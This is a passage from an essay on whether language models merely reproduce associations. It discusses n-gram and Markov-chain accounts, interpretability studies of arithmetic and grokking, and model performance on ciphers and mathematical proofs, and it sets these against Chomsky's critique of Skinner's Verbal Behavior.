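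Neural networks extended this sharing by using lists of numbers instead of classes, with similar lists for similar words. The lists were not enough by themselves because, as Millière and Buckner note, averaging the lists for the words in a phrase loses their order, so "a law book" and "a book law" come out the same. Current models also use the position of each token, and self-attention lets them draw on a token 15 words back as directly as on the previous one.

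### How well counts predict a trained network

A trained network could have all this machinery and still mostly reproduce word counts. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this with a small model trained on simple children's stories. He wrote several hundred rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps, ignores or allows a substitute for each token. For example, a rule might count which words in the training stories followed "loved to" when it came after any one word at the start of a sentence.

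For each prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token up to 79 percent of the time. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, they agreed 68 percent of the time.

Nguyen calls this a description, not an explanation, because he chose each rule after looking at the model's prediction. When he fixed a single rule in advance, based on the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreement on the children's stories fell to 56.7 percent. Most of what is interesting may be how the right rule is selected, and his method does not explain that. Hull's theory had a similar problem, because its adjustable parts made it easier to fit a result than to predict one.

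In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used one formula for all words instead of choosing a rule for each. They fitted it separately to more than 1,400 snapshots of models during training, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, using the probabilities each snapshot gave to words in sentences outside its training data. The formula combined how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

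Early in training, when the models mainly favored common words, the formula accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the logarithms of these probabilities. That share then dropped sharply, though never below half. It dropped most in the largest models, which by then were already outperforming smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models go on to use more complex cues.

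Simple statistics therefore account for much of what these models do with ordinary sentences. But ordinary sentences are a weak test, as ordinary trips were for the taxi models, because a formula that fits most common words could still miss the cases that require more than simple statistics.

Evidence also suggests that the networks do not simply store the table of counts. When Llama 2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, the longest-match program still favored that token more than 20 percent of the time. A network that had stored the whole table would have given fewer of these tokens such low probabilities.

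Agreement with n-gram counts is a poor guide to mechanism in people, too. Michaelov and Levy (2026) found in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that the models whose predictions most resemble n-gram counts best predict how long people's eyes rest on words as they read. Stronger models can do worse. By this measure, human readers resemble an n-gram model more than the strongest language models do, but this doesn't show that readers only count words.

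### Why calling a model a Markov chain says little

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. In 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov applied the idea to 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The next letter was a vowel 66 percent of the time after a consonant, but only 13 percent of the time after a vowel.

A language model with a limited context is also a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows this by treating the entire text in the model's context as a single state. Because the weights are fixed, each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. With T possible tokens and a context of up to K tokens, there are about Tᴷ states. Llama 2 has 32,000 possible tokens and a context of 4,096, so it has about 10¹⁸⁴⁵³ states. The description is useful for proving things about what a model will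 produce in the long run.

This description explains almost nothing about how the model works, because it applies to any program with a fixed amount of memory, including one that plays chess or checks proofs. It gives the probability of each continuation but not how the program computes it. The program could look up the probability in a table or work it out.

Llama 2 has far fewer weights than the chain has contexts, so it cannot store a complete table. It must use the same weights for enormous numbers of different contexts, including ones that have never occurred before. Miller and Chomsky's count is a good argument against a learner that stores a separate value for every context, but it fails against a trained network, which does not have to learn those values one at a time.

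The count is not enough to determine what the weights have in common across contexts. They might encode general rules, or associations between kinds of words like those in Pereira's model. Chomsky's proof about nesting still applies to a network with a limited context, which must fail at some depth. But it applies equally to people, so the relevant comparison is how many levels of nesting each can handle and what mistakes each makes beyond that.

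## A simple mechanism can need a long explanation

It is easiest to tell whether a network has learned a rule or a large set of associations when someone can write out both in full, as with addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. After 112 the count starts again at 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number can have 113 values, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

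One explanation of how a learner does this is a table of associations that links each pair to its answer. Like the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, it involves only one kind of step, but a complete table needs 12,769 entries, and the learner has none for pairs it has never practiced. Another explanation is that the learner follows a rule, adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The rule takes one line to state and covers every pair, but the learner has to be able to represent quantities, add them, compare the total with 113 and subtract. The table is therefore a simpler mechanism than the rule, even though it takes much longer to write out.

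Letting similar pairs share an answer, much as Pereira's model let similar words share their statistics, would hardly shorten the table. Two pairs with only one number in common always have different answers, so copying an answer from one to the other is always wrong. Copying does work if the learner has practiced the same two numbers in reverse order, but after practice on a random 30 percent of the pairs, that would cover only about 30 percent of the rest.

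### A small network that learned a rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 3,830 of the pairs, or 30 percent. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

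The network had learned a rule, though not the one that people use. Picture a dial with 113 marks. The network turns a pointer to the mark for the first number, a, then turns it further by the second number, b. With 100 and 20, the pointer passes the top and stops at 7. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest where the pointer stopped:

score of c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

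Here k is the number of marks the pointer moves for each unit. With k = 1, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and its neighbor, 8, scores 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network mainly used five dials, on which each unit moves the pointer 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. If the five dials count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 8 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the contribution of any one of the five dials made the errors much larger, while keeping only those five contributions made them smaller. A formula built from the five dials alone accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores.

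They also followed how the rule developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the practiced pairs. It gradually built the dials over the next 8,000, and lost the memorized answers only after that. Its accuracy on the practiced pairs stayed near 100 percent while it switched methods, so a test on those pairs could not have revealed the change.

The network made the switch only when training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights, or a similar pressure. The dials solve the task with smaller weights than the memorized answers do, so they survived the shrinking. Because this pressure favored a compact method, we cannot assume that other networks also end up with one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms even for this one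 task.

The length of an explanation also depends on the terms available for stating it. Earlier researchers found that networks doing multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every possible dial at once, which suggested a long and messy mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mechanism looked messy because it was described in terms suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. A network trained on these products had learned to multiply this way. Described in terms of exponents, its method was about as compact as the one for addition.

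### Language models that add with thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in four language models trained on ordinary text. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the model had to answer immediately with a single token. To find the parts that mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how much the answer shifted. In the smaller of the two Llama 3 models, each of the four operations needed only about 200 neurons (individual internal quantities) in each of the last 16 layers, or about 3,200 in total.

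Most of these neurons did something very narrow. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to a rule of this kind.

Narrow rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one rule favors results from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates. A second favors even results, which leaves 16, and a third favors results ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A few more rules like these would single out 158. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum made the model fail at it far more often than disabling the same number of other neurons.

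This is not a table of sums, since there are 501,501 additions of whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, far more than 3,200. But the school method of adding column by column takes a few lines and never fails, while these models made mistakes. On the sums that the model got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support. Gaps in the list did not cause these mistakes, since those sums had, on average, more applicable rules than the ones the model got right.

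The long list of rules was the true account. The shortest explanation of the correct answers, that these models used the school method, was wrong. The list also resembles what people mean when they call a model's steps associations, because each rule links a pattern to some answers. But "a result between 150 and 180" is not a pattern in the prompt. The model must combine the two numbers before a neuron can respond to that range, so these links differ from a stimulus-response connection between one word and another.

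Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the finding has limits. They chose the categories of rule themselves, and the models they studied represented each number up to some size as one token. A model that takes in one digit at a time, or one that writes out its working, might use a different method.

### Preferring simple mechanisms and preferring short theories

Psychologists who study animals have argued for more than a century about which kind of simplicity to prefer. In the 1890s, C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. His advice, known as Morgan's canon, concerns mechanisms and doesn't limit the length of the explanation. Voudouris (2026) notes in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* that the simpler hypothesis still tends to be the default.

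The best argument for defaulting to associative explanations is that associative learning has independent support in a great many species, so using it again adds no new process to the theory. People also readily see planning and insight in behavior that requires neither, and the default makes researchers look for evidence before they infer either one.

The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich argues that these considerations do not justify a blanket preference. Rats do form associations, but this does not show that an association produced the behavior in question. She also doubts that anyone has a settled way of counting mental processes. The 3,200 neurons illustrate this problem. One could say they all carry out a single kind of process, which links a pattern to some answers, or one could count rules about ranges and rules about even numbers as different kinds.

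Epstein (1984), in *The Principle of Parsimony and Some Applications in Psychology*, comes closer to preferring short theories. When two theories account for the same facts, he recommends the one that is briefer and more general, refers to observable things, and has assumptions that are easy to give up. He thought cognitive explanations often failed this standard. But its conditions can conflict. The table for addition modulo 113 refers only to observable pairs and answers, while the rule is much briefer and more general.

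The best argument for short theories is about evidence. Someone could build a table to fit any 3,830 answers, even random ones, so a good fit to those answers is not evidence that the table is right. The one-line rule also predicts the other 8,900 or so answers, and it would probably get most of them wrong if the learner were doing something else. A short theory that passes this test deserves more confidence than a list that someone extended after each result. This is why it mattered that stimulus-response theorists kept adding machinery. But the argument gives no reason to expect a short mechanism before anyone has run the test.

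Mike Dacey, another philosopher of psychology, argued in 2016 that psychologists appeal to several kinds of parsimony, that these often conflict, and that no general principle ranks them. Each appeal has to rest on background knowledge about the case. The two arithmetic studies fit this view well. The small network trained on one task for thousands of passes, under steady pressure toward small weights. The language models had to predict every kind of text, in which any particular three-digit subtraction is rare, so a collection of roughly correct rules may have been good enough. This explanation of why their methods differ is a guess, but it is based on facts about training rather than a general preference for simplicity.

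Voudouris proposes using simplicity to invent hypotheses but not to choose between them. The most successful deflationary work on language models fits this proposal. It began with a very simple idea about what the models are, derived predictions from it, and tested them.

### Predicting mistakes from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the models' main training task, next-token prediction. They predicted that a model would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

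One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy", and only "owl" decodes it. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why the probability of the answer could still matter:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

If the model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second could not change the outcome. If it applies the cipher imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for some wrong answers, so the second can matter. Suppose the letters fit "owl" 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more probable as text in this sentence. Then "own" wins by 50 to 1. GPT-4 did write "own" when the correct decoding was an odd sentence about building a bridge "of their owl".

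GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13 percent when it was a jumble of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 percent. GPT-4 could spell 99.9 percent of the words in a separate test, so spelling was not the obstacle.

They also predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80 percent of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32 percent. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82 and 80 percent. With one unusual cipher, GPT-4 replaced a sentence about a university professor with the opening of Hamlet's best-known speech.

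These results are strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4 reliably applied a general decoding rule, because such a rule would work equally well for any words and any shift. McCoy and colleagues also made testable predictions, which the comparison with numbers could easily have contradicted. Hull's explanations of maze learning were rarely tested as clearly.

But the successful prediction was about which cases are hard, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly did not claim that the hard ones are impossible. GPT-4 still got 13 percent of the jumbled sentences right, which needs an explanation too. Nobody had written those sentences before, so GPT-4 could not have recalled them, and it is very unlikely to have guessed a whole one correctly. It must have had some way of converting letters, and the probability of the answer then distorted the result. The prediction came from the training task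 and leaves open whether GPT-4 converted the letters with one rule or thousands.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, an OpenAI model given extra training in working through problems step by step. On the ciphers, o1 scored 92 percent for the most probable answers and 47 percent for the least probable. But the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For instance, o1 scored 100 percent at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent from the second letters.

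The old pattern came back when the tasks were harder. When every word in the list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also tended to write more reasoning before improbable answers. *CipherBank* (2025) found a related difference between ordinary chat models and reasoning models. The chat models' wrong answers tended to be fluent but far from correct, while the reasoning models seemed to understand the cipher but made mistakes applying it. An answer's probability as text therefore still influenced these models, but it explained less of what they could do as training changed.

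### A proof with a construction nobody had written down

Decoding a jumbled sentence is new behavior in a modest sense, since it applies an old method to new words. Mathematical research is a much harder case. In May 2026, an OpenAI model used ideas from a distant field to disprove Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

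Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 5, in clock arithmetic like the small network's but with a bigger prime. If every equation can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because choosing one value determines the values connected to it. Khot conjectured that if only 99 percent can hold at once, finding values that satisfy even 1 percent is NP-hard. Roughly, this means no fast method exists unless thousands of other famously hard problems also have one.

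Proofs in this area depend on codes, which are ways of writing out a possible solution with so much repetition that a few spot checks will expose an error. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read OpenAI's paper the night it appeared. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she called its code "completely new" and "bizarre", and said it was neither of two well-known ones. She complained that the paper mentioned a great deal of earlier work without explaining how it could be used.

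About three weeks later, after working through the proof with Khot and others, she had a more specific view of the new construction and could relate it to familiar parts. In her summary, included in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is decades old, and earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with it had got stuck. The new code, which branches like a tree, gets around the limitations that had stopped them.

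Resemblance to training text does not separate a valid proof from an invalid one, which is a difficulty for the view that the model only produced text resembling its training text. Listing the associations behind each sentence might not be too hard, since the paper uses the ordinary phrases of complexity theory. But a proof with one wrong sign looks almost exactly like a correct one. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers from the same release a day later because of sign errors. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also exists in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

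The list would also need an entry for the new code, which no earlier text could have supplied. A defender can answer that the model recombined old ideas, and Moshkovitz's summary partly supports this, but a list of possible combinations would also be long. If a field has 1,000 known ideas and a proof needs ten of them, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, before deciding how to fit them together. Almost all of these combinations would fail. The account therefore needs a procedure for picking out the promising ones, and most of the explanation would consist of describing that procedure.

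Human mathematicians recombine old ideas too. Three weeks before OpenAI's release, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students posted a proof of a weaker statement related to the conjecture, and according to Huxiu, they also constructed a new code to do it. So building on earlier work isn't evidence that a proof came from association alone.

An account based on resemblance would naturally have predicted an attempt like those already in the literature, using one of the familiar codes, and such attempts had failed. That prediction gets some of the starting material right but misses the step that mattered. The approach of McCoy and colleagues does better because it predicts only that an unprecedented proof would be harder to produce than a familiar one, which is compatible with success.

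The opposing view, that the model reasons, did not predict the new code either. Someone who held it might have expected models to settle open problems eventually, but the view doesn't specify which problems they would settle or what constructions they would use. The rule for addition modulo 113 determines every answer in advance, and nobody has an explanation of mathematical discovery, by people or programs, that comes close to doing that.

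The proof rules out a table of stored answers, but it does not show that the model's method is compact. Llama 3's arithmetic looked like the work of a general procedure until Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons, and a finished proof is just as poor a guide to the method that produced it. A very large number of narrow rules, combined with a search that discards failed attempts, might be enough to find a new code. If so, the true explanation of the discovery would be far longer than the proof.

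## Chomsky's charge that Skinner's terms were either false or empty

An explanation has to specify something that could turn out to be wrong. The narrow rules in Llama 3's arithmetic did this, because each one specified which results should make a neuron active. Chomsky (1959) argued in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that Skinner's explanations of speech did not meet this standard.

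### What Skinner set out to do

In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) treated speech as behavior that works through other people. A thirsty person can walk to the tap, or say "water" and have someone else bring it. Skinner thought that in both cases the results of similar behavior in the past determine how probable the behavior is now. He wanted to identify the circumstances that lead a person to say a particular thing and work out how those circumstances combine. He spent 23 years on this work, which he called a functional analysis.

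Skinner sorted utterances by what controls them instead of by their grammar. A mand, such as "Pass the salt", depends on what the speaker lacks or wants to avoid. A tact, such as "fox", is a response that an object or event makes more probable. An intraverbal is a response to other words, as when "two plus two" prompts "four". Autoclitics, such as "not", "I imagine" and the order of words, modify the speaker's other responses.

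Skinner thought most utterances had several causes at once. The introduction to the 2020 edition gives the example of a customer ordering coffee. The smell of coffee, the printed menu, the waitress's question and another customer's order can all make the word "coffee" more likely. Weak hints can also add up. "President", "Virginia", "false teeth" and "cherry tree" would probably lead an American to say "George Washington", though none would be likely to do so alone.

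In a 1992 foreword to Skinner's book, the behavior analyst Jack Michael points out that Skinner introduced new names but almost no new principles. Skinner took his principles from his work with animals and applied them to hundreds of examples from literature, humor and daily life. Another admirer grants in a second foreword that Skinner gave "hardly any experimental evidence" for his claims about speech.

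Chomsky accepted that, without evidence from the brain, anyone who studies the causes of behavior has to work from what reaches the organism and what it does. But he was surprised by how simple Skinner thought the relation between the two was. Skinner claimed that psychologists could extend laboratory methods to people "without serious modification", and that the speaker's own contribution was slight.

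### The dilemma

Chomsky's central argument has five steps:

1. In an experiment with a rat, "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings, because the experimenter can identify the light, the press and the pellet separately.
2. When Skinner applies these words to speech, he either keeps their laboratory meanings or stretches them.
3. If he keeps them, his statements cover almost no speech, and they are false of the rest.
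4. If he stretches them, his statements cover everything, but only by restating ordinary talk about meaning and wanting in less precise words.
5. On either reading, then, the experiments with animals do not support his account of speech.

Chomsky thought the book seemed convincing because Skinner moved between the two readings. The experiments made the account look scientific, and the loose use of the words made it look comprehensive.

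A version of the problem already arises for rats. In 1938, Skinner counted events as stimuli and responses only if experiments showed that they were lawfully related. Behavior is then lawful by definition, but much of what a rat does doesn't count as behavior. If instead any event that affects the rat is a stimulus and any movement is a response, the terms cover everything the rat does, but nobody has shown that all of it follows laws.

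Skinner never answered the review. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpts from *Verbal Behavior* include a lecture in which he recalled receiving the review as a 55-page typescript. He read half a dozen pages of the typescript, decided that Chomsky had missed the point, and stopped reading.

Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had worked with Meehl on latent learning, published the best-known reply in 1970. He argued that Skinner had offered the hypothesis that laws found in the laboratory also hold for speech. A hypothesis can be testable before anyone has tested it, and scientists routinely extend terms from controlled experiments to cases they cannot control. David Palmer, another behavior analyst, defended the book on similar grounds in 2006. A physicist, for example, can explain the path of a falling leaf by gravity and air resistance without having measured the gusts that moved it.

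This reply is aimed at the second step. Skinner could keep the laboratory meaning of "stimulus" while admitting that he does not know what the stimulus was in a particular conversation. But the comparison with the leaf works only if someone could find out what the stimulus was. An instrument can measure a gust of wind without reference to the leaf. Skinner similarly needs a way to identify the stimulus or the reinforcer without relying on the remark it is supposed to explain.

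### A painting that prompts "Dutch"

Skinner gave the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" to illustrate stimulus control. He held that "extremely subtle properties" of the painting control the remark. Chomsky replied that the person might instead have said that the painting clashes with the wallpaper or is hanging too low, or asked "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could explain each of these remarks by naming another property of the painting. By the same reasoning, someone who looks at a red chair and says "red" is responding to its redness, and someone who says "chair" is responding to whatever makes it a chair.

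An object has at least as many properties as there are ways to describe it, so this kind of explanation is always available. But it predicts nothing, because the theorist identifies the property only after hearing the remark. With the pigeons that pecked at a yellow triangle, Skinner instead chose the color first, then changed it and counted the pecks.

An experimenter could treat "Dutch" the same way. She could show someone a hundred paintings, ask where each was painted, and then alter the light, the subject or the brushwork to see which changes affect the answers. If only the brushwork mattered, it would be the controlling property, and she could use it to predict the answer for a new painting. Chomsky conceded that we can control which property a person responds to in "highly artificial cases". This concedes more than it seems to, because most experiments are artificial.

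The experiment depends on the question as well as the paintings. Asking "Where was this painted?" makes "Dutch" more likely and "hideous" less likely, so a painting does not have to determine a remark by itself. MacCorquodale complained that Chomsky neglected this part of Skinner's theory, in which a stimulus has its effect only in combination with other conditions.

But much of the explanation then comes from the question. "Which school is this?" and "What nationality was the artist?" have a similar effect, although they share hardly any words with the first question. The three questions mean roughly the same thing, but Skinner hoped to explain meaning by stimulus control, so he would need a way to group such questions without relying on his own understanding of them.

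Chomsky's objection therefore succeeds against Skinner's after-the-fact account of "Dutch", but it does not show that every claim about stimulus control of speech is empty. It is strongest against Skinner's accounts of whole sentences. Skinner wrote that "an extremely complex stimulus situation" controls the sentence "The boy runs a store". The only available description of that situation is that the boy runs a store, so the explanation repeats the sentence.

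### Names of people the speaker has never met

Skinner defined a proper noun as a response under the control of a specific person or thing. Chomsky replied that he had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without having been stimulated by the man or the city. If control means that the stimulus makes the response more likely, people should be more likely to say a friend's full name when the friend is facing them, but generally they are not.

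Skinner can answer this last point by specifying the circumstances. If a host asks "Who's at the door?", a guest is much more likely to say "Alice Jones" when Alice Jones is standing there than when someone else is. The claim about probability is literally true in that case, and an experimenter could test it.

Skinner defined a proper noun as a response controlled by the person or thing it names. Chomsky's use of "Eisenhower" is hard to explain this way, since he had never met Eisenhower. Skinner could call the name an intraverbal response, which is one controlled by other words. For example, someone who has read that Eisenhower commanded the Allied forces in Europe may say his name when asked who commanded them. But then Eisenhower himself doesn't control the response, so Skinner's definition is false.

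Chomsky also doubted that intraverbal responses could explain as much as Skinner wanted. Practice might explain why a student answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but not why the same student can make a sensible guess the first time someone asks about the seat of the French government or the chief target of the German blitzkrieg. A behaviorist who says that the student generalizes from similar questions must specify in advance which questions count as similar in order to predict the answer.

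Most speech is about things that are not present. Skinner called a returning envoy's report of what he had observed abroad an instance of "remote stimulus control". He treated "There was an elephant at the zoo" as a response to current stimuli, some of them inside the speaker. He did not consider such private events mysterious, and he thought that whether anyone could observe them depended on the observer's position and tools. But in 1957 nobody had the tools to identify the internal stimulus for a sentence about an elephant, so Skinner was promising an explanation more than giving one.

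Chomsky's best argument about control concerns meaning. Suppose the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with spines. "Vertebrate" and "creature with a heart" then apply to the same animals but mean different things. If the animals are the stimuli, Skinner cannot tell the two expressions apart. He can say instead that different properties control them, having a spine for the first and having a heart for the second. He must then add that a single property controls both "vertebrate" and "creature with a spine". The obvious reason to think so is that these two expressions mean the same thing, which is the fact he wanted to explain.

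Chomsky acknowledged that the traditional account of meaning has the same difficulty, and he did not claim to have solved it. He objected that philosophers had carefully separated what a word refers to from what it means, while Skinner's term "control" covers both without distinguishing them. MacCorquodale's defense of untested hypotheses does not address this objection, because more data would not supply a distinction that Skinner's vocabulary lacks.

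### Reinforcers that never reach the speaker

Skinner stated as a law that behavior becomes stronger when a reinforcing stimulus follows it. Chomsky pointed out that this is true by definition, because Skinner called a stimulus reinforcing only if it had that effect. Chomsky thought the definition suited studies of how different schedules of food affect a rat, but was useless for explaining ordinary life.

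Meehl had proposed a way out of the circle in 1950. An experimenter who finds that a food pellet strengthens bar pressing can predict that it will also strengthen some other response, such as pulling a chain. This prediction could fail, so the law gains content. To apply this method to speech, a psychologist would have to find out what reinforces a person in one situation before using that reinforcer to explain what the person says in another.

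Many of the examples Chomsky collected from the book do not allow this. Skinner wrote that a writer's words may reach readers for centuries, and that the writer's "net reinforcement may be great" even if it is neither frequent nor immediate. He also thought that artists are reinforced by their works' effects on other people, and that a person may find it reinforcing to hear his own name when nobody has said it. In some of these cases the supposed reinforcer occurs when the speaker is absent or dead, and in others it never occurs.

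The literal claim is false because an event that never reaches the writer cannot strengthen anything the writer does. If "reinforced" means only that the writer hopes for readers, the claim may be true, but it says no more than that the writer wants readers. Chomsky concluded that Skinner was using "X is reinforced by Y" in place of several ordinary phrases, including "X wants Y" and "X likes Y", and that this obscured the differences between them.

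A defender of Skinner can appeal to past readers instead of future ones, and say that the writer continues because praise for earlier work made writing more probable. This version fits the theory better, since only past events can have strengthened a habit. It is also testable in principle, but it does little to explain why a writer would persist for years without encouragement.

Skinner relied heavily on automatic reinforcement, in which behavior produces its own reward. Chomsky cited Skinner's remark that a man talks to himself "because of the reinforcement he receives", where the only evidence of the reward is the talking. The introduction to the 2020 edition has a better example. Most people have never played a harp, but they could pick out the opening of "Yankee Doodle" by plucking strings and noticing when they got closer. A child might learn to pronounce a word the same way, with no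 adult correcting each attempt. This explanation has content because the tune or word is fixed beforehand, so an observer can predict what the attempts will come to resemble.

Skinner's account of requests has the same weakness as his remark about the man who talks to himself. He held that a request, which he called a "mand", depends on deprivation, which an experimenter measures in rats by the hours since they last ate or drank. "Pass the salt" might just fit this pattern, but Chomsky asked what deprivation lies behind "Give me the book" or "Let me fix it". At any moment a person has gone without countless things for hours. We pick out the book because the speaker asked for it, so calling the speaker "book-deprived" just means that they want the book.

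### Measuring the strength of a response

Skinner's basic quantity was the strength of a response, which he defined as its probability at a given time. An experimenter can measure this in a rat by counting lever presses per minute. A person may say a sentence only once in a lifetime, so Skinner accepted other evidence, such as the speed, loudness and pitch of speech and whether the person immediately repeats the words. He considered overall frequency relevant but misleading.

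Chomsky objected that these measures do not agree. Suppose an owner shows a guest a prized painting. The guest could shout "Beautiful!" repeatedly without pausing, or look at it for a long time and then murmur the word. The murmur may please the owner just as much, but by Skinner's measures it is a very weak response. Skinner also described evidence for a scientific theory as strengthening it. Chomsky noted that, taken literally, this means scientists could confirm a theory by forcing large crowds to shout it. Skinner presumably meant that the evidence gives people better reason to believe the theory, but then "strength" no longer measures how anyone speaks.

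Measures of response strength can disagree without discrediting the concept if a good theory explains when each one is misleading. Skinner did not supply such a theory. He said that everyone in the culture fully understands the signs of strength, so measuring it depends partly on the listener's ordinary understanding.

Some behavior analysts have since come close to Chomsky's view. In *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020) argue that it is unclear what response strength applies to or how to measure it. They compare a student who whispers to a neighbor throughout a lecture with one who yells a single answer in four years at university. Which response is stronger may depend on the period one considers. Experimenters also measure strength in different ways. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) cites one team that used both the rate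 of responding and its resistance to change, and another that used the delay before a response.

Palmer has defended the concept of response strength. As Simon and colleagues describe his view, a response can have some strength before it occurs, and each cue adds to that strength. Possible responses compete until one occurs. Palmer uses this idea to explain why people react faster to the word "robin" after reading "bird", and why someone who would not say "Darwin" after hearing "famous male" might say it after also hearing "natural selection".

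These effects of cues are measurable, so the idea is not empty. The question is whether hidden strength explains them or only describes them. Simon and colleagues apply MacCorquodale and Meehl's earlier distinction. A wire's electrical resistance is simply a relation between voltage and current, whereas Neptune was posited to explain the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers could then look for it. According to Simon and colleagues, Palmer sometimes treats strength like resistance and sometimes like Neptune. He does think that physical events correspond to strength, and he counts recordings of the brain's electrical activity as one indication.

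The claim that hints add up shows why the choice matters. In an invented example, one person in 100 says "Darwin" after "famous male", 30 say it after "natural selection", and 90 say it after both. These probabilities do not add up, since 1 and 30 make only 31. A theorist can still maintain that the strengths add, but strength must then be something other than probability and needs its own scale. Behaviorists have supported this objection of Chomsky's more than his objections to other particular terms.

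### Experiments that changed what people said

Chomsky claimed that Skinner's terms, taken literally, cover "almost no aspect of linguistic behavior", but one of his footnotes contains evidence against this. He cites Leonard Krasner's 1958 survey of several dozen experiments, most of them successful, in which the experimenter said "good" or "right" whenever a person did something specific, such as using a plural noun. People then used more plural nouns, usually without realizing it. The experimenters could identify the reinforcer and count the responses separately, so Skinner's terms kept their laboratory meanings. Chomsky accepted this as a real and partly unexpected success but thought it was unclear what it revealed about normal speech.

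*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) describes a similar, later experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who tested mothers and their 8-month-old infants in 2003. After a period of familiarization and ten minutes of observation, the mothers spent ten minutes responding to their babies by smiling and moving closer. One group did this when the baby made a sound, while the other group's responses did not depend on the baby's sounds. The babies in the first group made more sounds, and of higher quality. Both groups of mothers behaved in much the same way, so the difference probably came from the timing of their responses.

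Skinner's categories do more than paraphrase ordinary talk of meaning, because they have led to at least one prediction that such talk would not suggest and that could turn out to be false. We would ordinarily expect a child who knows what "on the left" means to use it both to make a request and to describe where something is. Skinner treated these as separate responses with separate causes, so a child might learn one without the other. In 1985, Lamarre and Holland found this pattern in a small group of preschool children. The separation is not general, since children in other studies have sometimes carried a word over from one use to the other.

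Therapists have also found the classification useful. According to *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* (2024), Skinner's book prompted much less basic research than his work with animals did, but it was fundamental to methods for treating language difficulties in young children.

The literal reading therefore covers more speech than Chomsky allowed. But the experiments on plural nouns and babbling measured how often people produce a kind of word or sound. They do not explain why a speaker chose one sentence over another, or what the sentence means. Most of the examples in Skinner's book involve these harder questions.

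Sturdy and Nicoladis want researchers to rule out operant conditioning before proposing any new mechanism for learning language. Part of their case is open to Chomsky's objection. They count the special style of speech adults use with young children among the facts that fit conditioning, but they also note that learning theory does not predict this style and would be equally compatible with its absence. The style therefore does not support the theory. Their prediction that children should respond faster in similar social situations as they get older is better, because a study could show that it is false.

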